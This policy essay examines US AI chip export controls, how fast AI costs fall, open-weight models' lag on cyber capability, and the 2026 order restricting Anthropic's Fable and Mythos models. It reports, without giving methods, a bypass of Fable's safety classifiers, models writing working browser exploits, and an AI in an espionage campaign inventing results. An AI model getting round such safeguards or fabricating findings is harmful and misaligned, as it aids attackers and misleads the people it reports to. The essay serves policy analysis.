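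The 2023 rule also required licences for sales to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and dozens of other countries. Officials could approve these sales, but in May 2024 Bloomberg reported that they had slowed or stopped answering applications for large shipments to the Gulf during a national security review. Its unnamed sources said officials wanted time to decide how companies should use advanced chips abroad, including who would run and secure the data centres.

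On that account, officials intended the 2024 delay, but they wanted time to write a policy and negotiate, whereas Toner wants time for hospitals and software companies to strengthen their defences. The evidence of intent is weaker for 2023. Nvidia disclosed that August that it needed licences for some Middle Eastern customers, but a new licence requirement would slow sales even if nobody wanted it to.

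The Gulf delay postponed large purchases but didn't prevent them. Microsoft said in November 2025 that earlier licences had let it install the equivalent of 21,500 A100 chips in the Emirates, and that it had received licences in September for the equivalent of 60,400 more. Also in November, 18 months after the reported slowdown, the Commerce Department allowed the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's much newer GB300 chips. Some of the wait probably came from the change of president and bargaining over investment rather than from paperwork and security review.

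The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) had meanwhile offered a faster route. A data centre in certain countries could apply once for trusted status, disclosing a great deal at the start. Once it was approved, its suppliers could ship chips without a separate licence each time. The host government also had to promise that the technology would be safe and secure, as Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported.

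### The diffusion framework

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS published the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. It extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to the whole world and added one for the weights of the most advanced closed models. It then divided countries into three groups:

- The United States and 18 allies and partners could buy chips with few restrictions. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the exception that spared the 18 from individual licences.
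- Most other countries each had a cap for 2025 to 2027. Officials would normally approve sales below the cap and refuse those above it.
- China and other countries under US arms embargoes remained under the presumption of denial.

BIS set the caps in total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's calculations per second by the length of the numbers it works with. The standard cap was 790 million TPP. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so a country could import about 50,000 of them over three years. Small orders, up to about 1,700 H100s per buyer a year, didn't count towards the cap. Companies that met strict security requirements could get permission to build much larger data centres.

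The framework would have delayed each large purchase by the middle group and capped total purchases. But companies did not have to comply until May 15, 2025, according to PRIA's *Government Now Controls Who Gets the Smart Robot Brains*. That month the Trump administration, facing protests from industry and allied governments, announced that it would not enforce the framework. The caps therefore never blocked a sale, although some buyers may have moved up or postponed orders in anticipation of them.

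The withdrawal also left companies unsure for 18 months which parts of the framework still reflected official policy. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS promised a replacement without settling what it would contain, and formally removed most of the framework only in November 2026.

### Nine conditions for selling an H200

The presumption of denial for China began to weaken with the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay within the 2023 limits. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for this chip too, and the company took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments. In July the government agreed to approve sales, but Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October.

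On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to China, and AMD its MI325X, in exchange for 25 percent of the proceeds, according to JD Supra. The H200 is almost six times as powerful as the H20. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) carried out the decision on January 15. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory speed within a set limit. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained off limits.

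To qualify for case-by-case review, an exporter must meet nine conditions.

| What the exporter must do | Main burden |
|---|---|
| Report the chip's specifications and the number shipped to US customers | Disclosure |
| Show that the sale will not delay US orders or take factory capacity from US customers | Time, because Chinese orders wait behind American ones, and disclosure |
| Keep total shipments to China within half of US shipments of the same chip | A limit on quantity |
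| Confirm that no military, weapons or blacklisted user will get the chips or use them remotely | Refusal of those users, and the cost of vetting the others |
| Give BIS the buyer's procedures for checking its own customers | Cost and disclosure |
| List remote users connected with China and seven other named places | Disclosure |
| Ensure that cloud providers do not pass models trained on the chips to undisclosed users without permission | Disclosure, and time when BIS must approve a new user |
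| Describe the physical security of the buyer's site | Cost and disclosure |
| Have an independent US laboratory test every shipment | Time and cost |

The laboratory may test a sample of each batch, but Morgan Lewis advises exporters to allow extra time and money for testing. The test also adds a journey, because TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan and the chips have to travel to the United States before they can go to China. The government collects its 25 percent as a tariff when the chips arrive in the United States, but this is a tax rather than compliance friction.

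Having to disclose their customers may discourage Chinese companies more than the wait for a license does. A cloud company in China would have to let an American supplier tell the US government who its remote customers are. It might prefer a slower Chinese chip that doesn't require this disclosure.

The quantity limit, set at half of US shipments, probably excluded most of the chips sellers wanted to ship. Companies applied to ship 3,444,160 chips between December 2025 and May 2026. To stay within the limit, they would first have needed to ship nearly 6.9 million of the same models to American customers. Yet in October 2025 Nvidia put its total shipments of Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, at about 4 million, excluding China. Some applications may have overlapped, with several sellers competing for one order.

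BIS's estimate of the extra paperwork covers almost none of these burdens. It expected 100 more applications a year and 28.3 more hours of work in total, but its own estimate of 29.7 minutes per application would make the total 49.5 hours. BIS expected more applications because companies are more likely to apply when officials judge each case than when they expect a refusal. The old policy had therefore stopped some sales before anyone applied for a license.

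### From approval to delivery

Between December and May, BIS approved 21 applications covering 879,868 chips, about 26 percent of the number requested. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) made these records public on November 19. The records include 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026). The approved licences carried the label "Approved, not shipped".

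In July, Kessler told the committee that a "trivial" number of H200s and similar chips had been shipped to China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Later figures show where most of the chips stopped.

| Measure | Number of chips | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Requested by Nvidia, AMD and other sellers | 3,444,160 | December 2025 to May 2026 |
| Approved by BIS | 879,868 | December 2025 to May 2026 |
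| Total that Beijing might allow in | Fewer than 200,000 | July 2026 |
| H200s in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval | About 600,000 | Early November 2026 |
| H200s delivered to several large internet companies | About 10,000 each | Early November 2026 |

The last three figures come from news reports based on unnamed sources. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story, gives all three and attributes the import limit to China's wish to depend less on American technology. If the stockpiled chips are licensed, Beijing's decision was the immediate obstacle to importing about two-thirds of the number BIS had approved. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so any chips that reached it lawfully had already met the American conditions for shipment.

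Beijing relaxed its block slightly in August. It began licensing imports case by case, but required companies to keep most of their chips outside the mainland, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Many of the chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. China had added its own, stricter licensing system to the American one.

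Nvidia's accounts help check these numbers. The company sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products in the quarter that ended on October 25, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At $30,000 to $40,000 each, that would be 60,000 to 80,000 chips. This roughly fits the report that several companies received 10,000 each. It does not fit a stockpile of 600,000, which would be worth at least $18 billion. Either most of the chips in Hong Kong did not yet count as sales, or the reported size of the stockpile is too high.

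On November 17 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China, but gave no reason. Its chair said only that national security dynamics were changing the market, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Kress didn't say whether the halt was permanent, so sales could resume.

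Deliveries were small even though Chinese demand was strong. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking over 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 cards, a weaker Nvidia product designed to comply with the export rules, for over $35 billion. In December 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had said that China was "rejecting" the H200 (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). He was right about the government's policy, but China's technology companies still wanted the chips.

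### End-use checks and smuggled chips

A condition on the use of a chip has little force unless officials can find out whether the buyer obeys it. BIS's end-use checks cover all kinds of controlled goods and reach less than 1 percent of exported items a year. If officials chose shipments at random, a company that diverted 20 would have at most an 18 percent chance of having at least one checked (1 − 0.99²⁰). BIS looks for risky transactions, so a buyer that already looks suspicious is more likely to be checked.

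Checks can work when a bad result has consequences. In October 2022 BIS warned that it would put companies on its main trade blacklist if their governments kept blocking inspections. By December it had removed about two dozen Chinese organisations from the Unverified List after China's commerce ministry helped complete the checks. But a favourable rating shows only where a server was on the day of the visit, and the inspector may not learn who is using it over the internet.

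Estimates of smuggling are very uncertain. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China the previous year, with a central estimate of 140,000. The Financial Times reported that restricted Nvidia chips worth at least $1 billion reached China in the three months after the April 2025 controls on the H20. That might be 25,000 to 33,000 chips at the prices above, or fewer at black-market prices. In December 2025 US prosecutors described a network that had exported or tried to export chips worth at least $160 million, so the cases prosecutors have made public are probably a small part of the total.

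If the central estimate is right, more restricted chips entered China illegally in 2024 than Nvidia sold there under licence in its autumn 2026 quarter. The high prices suggest that smugglers could not meet demand. Worldwide competition for AI hardware may also have raised prices, but they would probably not have tripled in one year if Chinese companies could easily get all the H200s they wanted.

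Licence applications can also expose possible smuggling. Nvidia's applications named several companies that the House committee, citing public reports, described as possible smuggling fronts. Congress learned the names because the form required them. The disclosure helps only if officials act on it before the chips leave, and BIS makes few of its checks that early.

### Where computing power went instead

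Chinese companies can rent time on AI chips in data centres abroad, and BIS had long held that remote access alone was not an export. Southeast Asia gained much of this business. The Malaysian state of Johor had few data centres in 2021 and within a few years became one of the region's largest hubs. Export controls were only one cause, since Malaysia offered cheap land and electricity, and neighbouring Singapore had paused approvals of new data centres from 2019 to 2022.

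The November 2026 rule tries to close this route. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies using foreign data centres to get round restrictions on shipments. An exporter needs a licence if it knows a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. That is about 760 H200s, enough for a substantial business but far too few for a frontier training cluster.

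The rule also requires licences for chips going to Malaysia and four other countries, because the Commerce Department judged that chips sent there had a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). An exemption for US-based companies may shift some new capacity in those countries from local or Chinese operators to American ones.

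Chinese chipmakers have also gained from the restrictions. By August 2026 domestic chips led the Chinese market, according to James. In June 2025 Kessler told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg later reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its main chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. A 910C performs about four-fifths as many calculations per second as an H200, so the H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong could perform more calculations per second than all the 910Cs Huawei planned to make that year.

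Beijing's import limit protects its chip industry by steering customers to Huawei, but it leaves Chinese AI companies short of chips for training, where Reuters reports that domestic alternatives have yet to match the H200. American controls also slow China's chip industry. Since December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) has restricted China's access to the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need and to more of the equipment for making them.

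Estimates of the gap in AI computing power between the United States and China depend on what researchers count. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI found that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it could identify, and China 15 percent, a ratio of five to one. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations compared production instead, projecting in December 2025 that Huawei's 2026 output would provide about 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's, a ratio of 25 to one.

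Neither ratio directly measures what Chinese AI companies can use. Epoch AI could identify only a fraction of the world's AI supercomputers, and it counted them by location, so a cluster in Malaysia that ByteDance rents would not count as Chinese. McGuire's comparison omits China's other chipmakers and the chips that Chinese companies import, smuggle or rent. It also compares one company's output with the chips Nvidia sells worldwide. The gap in usable computing power is therefore probably smaller than 25 to one, but still large.

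### How much of the delay came from friction

The H200's history allows a rough comparison between a presumption of denial and licence review with conditions. Customers outside China began receiving the chip in spring 2024. The presumption of denial kept it from lawful Chinese buyers until December 2025, about 20 months later. Another seven months passed before Kessler reported the first small shipments. Licence review and the American conditions can account for at most those seven months, and Beijing's import block probably caused part of that delay. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Kessler pressed staff to hurry, so the review was also faster than it might have been.

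Since July, American licensing friction has explained little of the chip shortage in China. Washington still refuses to allow sales of Blackwell chips and limits the number of H200s, while Beijing decides how many of the licensed chips may enter. The gap in computing power also reflects years of refusals, including the refusal to sell China the most advanced chipmaking machines. A government that copied only the American licensing paperwork and approved every application would probably not get the same result.

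The Gulf provides better evidence of what friction can do alone. US officials held up large sales for many months without formally refusing them, and buyers there had few good substitutes because other suppliers could not match Nvidia's chips in quality and volume. The delay ended when the officials had agreements they liked. But the delay affected governments and companies that wanted to build data centres, and nobody has shown that it kept a dangerous capability from a terrorist group or a criminal.

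Under the November rule, a delayed licence may have much the same effect as a refusal. According to Morrison Foerster, data centres that already provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue without risking future export restrictions. BIS's ordinary deadline for resolving an application is also 90 days, not counting pauses. An operator that applies in December could therefore miss the February deadline even if BIS eventually approves, and would then have to suspend service to its Chinese customers or risk the restrictions.

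## Whether the time bought outlasts falling costs

A company that waits six months for a licence to buy AI chips may need far fewer chips by the time the licence arrives, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing power. The value of a delay therefore depends partly on how quickly the dangerous capability is getting cheaper.

### How much time extra cost buys

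Suppose a capability costs *C* today and its cost falls *k*-fold a year, so that it costs *C*/*k*ᵗ after *t* years. A group with a budget of *B* can afford it once the cost falls to *B*. If compliance friction multiplies the group's costs by *f*, perhaps because it has to pay middlemen or black-market prices, the group must wait until *f* × *C*/*k*ᵗ falls to *B*. This adds ln *f*/ln *k* years to the wait (ln is the natural logarithm). The added delay doesn't depend on the budget, so the same multiplier delays a small group and a larger one equally, provided that neither could afford the capability at the start.

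Doubling costs causes a delay of about 3.2 months if costs fall 13-fold a year, or about 4.6 months if they fall sixfold.

| Annual fall in cost | Time bought by doubling the cost | By multiplying it by 10 | By multiplying it by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.7-fold | 5.4 months | 18 months | 36 months |
| Sixfold | 4.6 months | 15 months | 31 months |
| 13-fold | 3.2 months | 11 months | 22 months |
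| 75-fold | 1.9 months | 6 months | 13 months |

Heavier burdens bring diminishing returns, because raising costs 100-fold gains only twice as much time as raising them tenfold. If costs fall 13-fold a year, fees and paperwork that added 10 percent to a project's cost would gain about two weeks.

### How fast costs are falling

The 13-fold rate comes from Epoch AI. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch calculated the lowest cost of reaching a given score at different dates on five tests of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. The price fell 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics but only 7- to 10-fold for games. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a slower overall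 decline of 5- to 10-fold a year. At that rate, doubling the cost would buy between 3.6 and 5.2 months.

The sixfold rate, from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025), is an estimate of how quickly better methods reduce the computing power needed to train a model to a given standard. Epoch's figure is for the price of running a trained model. A criminal who rents a model pays the running price, while a government or company that wants its own model also has to pay for training.

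The dollar cost of training probably falls more than sixfold a year, because chips improve too. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that the speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips at a common type of AI calculation doubled every 1.43 years, while their prices doubled about every five years. At those rates, a dollar buys roughly 1.4 times as much computing each year. With a sixfold annual gain from better methods as well, training would become about 8.5 times cheaper each year, and doubling its cost would then buy 3.9 months of delay.

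The rate also depends on how new a capability is. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that the first company to reach a new level can briefly charge a premium before competition removes it. If dangerous capabilities follow the same pattern, extra cost delays proliferation the least just after a capability appears, when defenders have had the least time to prepare.

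Some of that early fall may reflect lower profit margins rather than better technology. Lower margins would help a customer who rents a model, but they wouldn't make a downloaded model cheaper to run on the user's own computers.

### A six-month wait with a fixed goal and in a race

Licensing imposes waits as well as higher costs. More than half of the firms in the CSIS survey said their reviews took more than 180 days on average. If prices fall 13-fold a year, the cost of running the same capability falls about 3.5-fold during a 180-day wait. If training needs fall sixfold a year, the computing power needed to train the same model falls about 2.4-fold over that time.

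Better training methods can let a buyer make up part of the time lost waiting for a licence. Suppose a company needs 180 days to train a model on a certain number of chips, but must first wait 180 days for a licence. By then, better methods have cut the training time to 74 days. The company finishes on day 254 instead of day 180, so the 180-day wait has delayed the model by only 74 days.

The calculation is different for a company competing to have the best model, because its rivals benefit from the same better methods and keep improving while it waits for chips. Epoch AI reports that the best models have gained about 14 points a year on its general index of capability since late 2024. At that pace, a company that always gets its chips six months late would stay about seven points behind, slightly less than the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

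The company stays behind only if the delay applies to each new generation of chips. After a single late delivery, it could buy the newest chips and catch up. A standing licence requirement could therefore help one country keep its lead over another. It offers less protection against a criminal, who only needs a model good enough to break into a hospital's badly defended computer network.

### Why cheaper AI also helps the leaders

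In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) argue that greater efficiency has two effects. The access effect lets more people train a model to a given standard, while the performance effect lets everyone get a better model for the same money. A dangerous capability can therefore spread widely while the biggest spenders stay ahead and discover the next one first.

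Suppose the leading company spends $1 billion on computing power to train a model and a small group can spend $1 million. If training becomes six times as efficient each year, the group could match today's leading model in about 3.9 years. But by then the leader could get the equivalent of 1,000 times as much training for its $1 billion. Leading companies also keep raising their budgets. According to *Sovereign by necessity*, the cost of the most advanced AI grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year.

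The economist Alex Tabarrok argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026) that open models are less of a threat than they seem because leading models are also becoming cheaper to run at any given level of performance. This should help defenders who have access to the leading models, but attackers may still accept an inferior or more expensive model if it has no safeguards and nobody monitors its use.

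Whether the leaders' advantage protects anyone depends on what they do with it. Pilz, Heim and Brown want the leading developers to test their models for dangerous capabilities and share what they learn. They also want governments to build defences or restrict the spread of particularly dangerous capabilities.

### How far open-weight models lag behind

If someone else trains and publishes a similar model, an attacker does not have to wait 3.9 years for training to become affordable. The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones is therefore a better guide to how long defenders have.

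The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured this lag for hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, with earlier closed models. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In longer attacks on simulated networks, it matched a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it used only a few networks. In tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, it had found a lag of six to 10 months.

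Epoch AI's figures do not show the same narrowing. For general capability, it found an average lag of four months from January 2026, compared with about three months in its October 2025 estimate. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) reported a longer lag for hacking. The two organisations use different tests, so their results don't establish whether the lag in hacking shrank or grew during 2026, but they suggest it was usually between four and seven months.

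Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 shows how much a lag of a few months can matter. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes tests by UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In one test, models had to turn 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, into working attacks. In another, they had to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

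| Result | Kimi K3 | Leading US closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the browser test | 32 percent | 76 percent on average |
| Browser flaws that let the model run any code it chose | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

The 76 percent average comes from *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). Kimi K3 also improved on GLM-5.2, which scored 24 percent on the browser test and reached step 11 on the network. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. According to TechInformed, Moonshot later released the model's weights.

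The assessment doesn't convert these results into months. The results also don't show that Kimi K3 could break into a well-run company, because the simulated network had no active defenders and the testers gave the model a way in. The testers also switched off the American models' safeguards, so the public versions would have refused more requests. Even so, the one successful attempt in ten shows that someone with a downloadable model could automate a complete attack on a small, badly defended network.

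Open-weight models also provide a rough check on how much time chip controls buy. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the best restricted chip performed 23.6 times as well as the best unrestricted one, until a change in US rules cut the ratio to 3.54. If training costs rose by the same multiples, the formula would predict lags of about 21 months before the change and 8.5 months after it. The measured lags are only four to seven months, even though the leading open-weight developers are Chinese. If costs fall sixfold a year, lags of that length correspond to a cost multiplier of only 1.8 to 2.8.

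This suggests that a large difference between individual chips can produce a much smaller difference in what companies can build. It doesn't measure what the controls achieved, though. Weaker chips may cost less, and Chinese companies can rent or smuggle better ones. They may also have smaller budgets than their American rivals, which would lengthen the lag even without controls.

### What defenders can do in weeks, months or a year

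A few weeks is enough to install available updates, change default passwords and disconnect services that don't need to be on the internet. These measures matter because, according to *Sovereign by necessity*, the AI-run campaigns observed so far exploited familiar weaknesses of this kind and did not break into systems whose owners had kept up with basic security.

Given a few months, a software company can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws in its own code, as the Firefox team did with early access to Mythos Preview. Other organisations can install better monitoring. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026, before Mythos Preview appeared, that attacks by AI models tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect.

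A hospital might need a year or more to replace equipment that no longer gets security updates, since it has to find the money and keep treating patients during the change. The 3.2 months gained by doubling an attacker's costs would not be enough. An adaptation buffer long enough for a browser company to prepare may still leave hospitals exposed.

Some defenders appear to have used the time they had in 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported a jump in disclosures of software flaws after Anthropic introduced Mythos. But most of the flaws that Anthropic had disclosed by late May were still unpatched.

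Firefox is another example of wasted time. Its developers publish fixes in the browser's public code before the update reaches users, and an attacker can study a fix to find the flaw. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026 report in which researchers gave such fixes to GLM-5.3, an open-weight model. It produced working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each, and each attack needed only one click from the victim.

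In these cases defenders had already found and repaired the flaws, but users were not yet protected. Mozilla could protect users sooner by shortening the time between publishing a repair and sending it out. Delaying the spread of GLM-5.3 would have given Mozilla more time to make that change. Without it, each new set of published repairs would have exposed users again once attackers had the model.

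### Where the calculation breaks down

The formula assumes that a group has to pay for a capability and that the capability's cost falls smoothly. An open release breaks both assumptions, because a group then needs only a computer that can run the published model, or the money to rent one.

How long a capability stays scarce can therefore depend on one developer's decision. In October 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it would publish the weights by November 4. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company removed hacking-related material from the model's training because it did not want to extend what AI could do in cyberattacks. On Moonshot's own test, the model scored 81.0 percent, against 90.5 percent for a similar version without these precautions. Even with the precautions, the model did better than its predecessor, and anyone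 with the weights can try to train the missing skills back in.

China's government also proposed that month to ban exports of AI technology that generates malware and restrict exports of AI tools that help find software flaws. If the final rules covered open-weight models, they could slow the fastest route to a dangerous capability at its source, which American controls on chip buyers cannot do directly.

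Theft has much the same effect as an open release for whoever gets the stolen weights. The thief avoids the cost of training, and a licence requirement for chips matters only if the thief lacks the hardware to run the model. A theft may also stay secret, so defenders could keep counting on months of preparation they no longer have.

Running a model can also be so cheap that multiplying the cost makes no practical difference. AISI estimated that a long attempt to attack its simulated network cost about $85 with the closed models Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which are both open-weight. Doubling $46 to $92 would hardly deter a criminal gang that hoped to steal millions. An identity check might, because the gang would have to reveal who it was, but nobody has to pass one to run a downloaded model.

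Other parts of an attack may get cheaper much more slowly than AI. In the espionage campaign Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, people had to check the AI's work because it exaggerated its findings and invented results. Suppose a project needs $1 million of computing power and $9 million of skilled labour. Even if computing became free, the total cost would fall by only a tenth. A rule that made the labour harder to obtain could then delay the project much longer than the formula predicts from the falling price of AI.

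The same reasoning applies to materials. Roodman and Bye found that the price of reading DNA has fallen about a quarter as fast as the price of AI. At that rate, falling prices would take about 13 months to cancel out a doubling of the cost, compared with 3.2 months for AI. Reading DNA is different from making it, so we can't use this figure to estimate how long DNA synthesis screening would delay an attacker. But it supports Kapoor and Narayanan's preference for controlling what a biological attacker needs besides information, as long as AI doesn't give the attacker a way to do without those things.

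## Whether officials can aim and control the delay

Slowing the spread of a capability by a few months helps defenders only if the delay affects likely attackers and officials end it once it has served its purpose. In June 2026, the US government struggled with both when it required licences for two AI models that people were already using.

### The order on Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests resembling hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, so Anthropic offered it only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and fixing software flaws.

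Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. on June 12. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter barred every foreign national from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order could cover people inside the country because US export rules treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner there as an export to that person's home country.

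The order was aimed at foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including its American customers.

The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, was an "is-informed letter", which tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that Commerce had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, and that the order departed from the department's long-standing view that remote access is not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to let BIS regulate remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers doubted BIS already could.

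| Date in 2026 | What happened | Which customers had access |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic released the models | The public (Fable) and selected partners (Mythos) |
| June 12 | Commerce required licences for foreign nationals | None |
| June 26 | Commerce exempted some organisations | Selected US organisations (Mythos only) |
| June 30 | Commerce withdrew the requirement | The public again from July 1 (Fable) |

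The June 26 exemption covered foreign employees of both Anthropic and the selected organisations. In effect, officials were now sorting people by employer instead of nationality. A Canadian engineer at an approved American power company could now use Mythos, while an American freelancer still couldn't use Fable, which had stronger safeguards.

Lutnick ended the requirement after 18 days. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government and cooperate on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

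### Competing explanations

The government cited two legal grounds for the order: its power to control emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule on items that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Neither ground explains why the order had to cover a British security researcher, and Mayer Brown found no precedent for using them against every foreigner.

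The immediate trigger seems to have been a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable identify software flaws despite its safeguards. Cyber Security News (2026) reports that reviewers at the National Security Agency also raised concerns. Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, describes two other theories in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*. Some people blamed Anthropic's sharing of a powerful model with a South Korean telecommunications company, and others blamed its dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a single-source report that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says officials never raised this with the company.

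The right remedy depends on which explanation is true. Better safeguards on Fable would address the Amazon report but would do nothing about a Chinese group that already had Mythos. If the order was retaliation, technical fixes were irrelevant. Officials lifted the controls after Anthropic had improved its safeguards, which best fits the explanation based on the Amazon report. Lutnick's public account was vaguer, saying that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026).

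Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass gave users nothing new. Several weaker models found the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic was testing its own product, but Krikorian and others had independently pointed out that models with similar hacking abilities were already available.

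### How new a danger has to be

Joseph Hoefer, a government relations strategist, distinguishes two ways of deciding when to control a model. Under an incremental-risk approach, officials ask whether the model lets an adversary do something existing tools don't. Under a capability-based approach, they act whenever a model has a sensitive capability, even if other models have it too. Anthropic's defence makes sense only under the first approach.

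Incremental risk is the better test of whether a delay will achieve anything, because removing one of several equivalent models barely slows an attacker. But officials may not know how new a capability is until someone has used it, and they can't withdraw a capability once it has spread, so they have some reason to act before they are certain. Alvin Wang Graylin and Jon Rosenwasser oppose the order in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (2026), but they accept that a model as strong as Mythos could give an attacker a real advantage against banks and infrastructure if its safeguards failed.

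Hoefer points out that the capability-based approach is also easier to administer. An official can confirm that a model writes working attack code without knowing what every other model in the world can do. An agency short of experts may therefore choose this approach and control more models than it needs to.

In a harsher criticism published by the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), James Lewis argues that the government overstated the danger and should instead require companies to use AI to find flaws in their own software. He also considers AI threats largely hypothetical, but the espionage campaign Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 makes that hard to accept. William Reinsch, who once ran US export controls, is less certain that a good option exists. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, he warns that strict controls encourage foreign substitutes, loose ones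 let technology leak to rivals, and technical fixes never last.

### What the 18 days achieved

The clearest result was a new classifier. Anthropic reports that it blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99 percent of cases, and that the government's testers agreed that its safeguards were very strong. But the classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, which leaves some defenders with a lasting burden. Recorded Future's *The Shift* notes that security researchers had complained about Fable's restrictions even before this change.

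The government also obtained Anthropic's promise to give officials early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, to notify them of significant bypasses, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. These commitments could make the next review faster and better informed, but the company had already worked with government testers for nearly two years and might have agreed to much of this anyway.

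There is little sign that the order delayed an attacker. Anyone who wanted to repeat what the Amazon researchers had done could have used one of the weaker models that stayed online. Shutting Fable down while Anthropic fixed the model might have prevented real harm if someone had found a much broader bypass, but Anthropic knew of none at the time.

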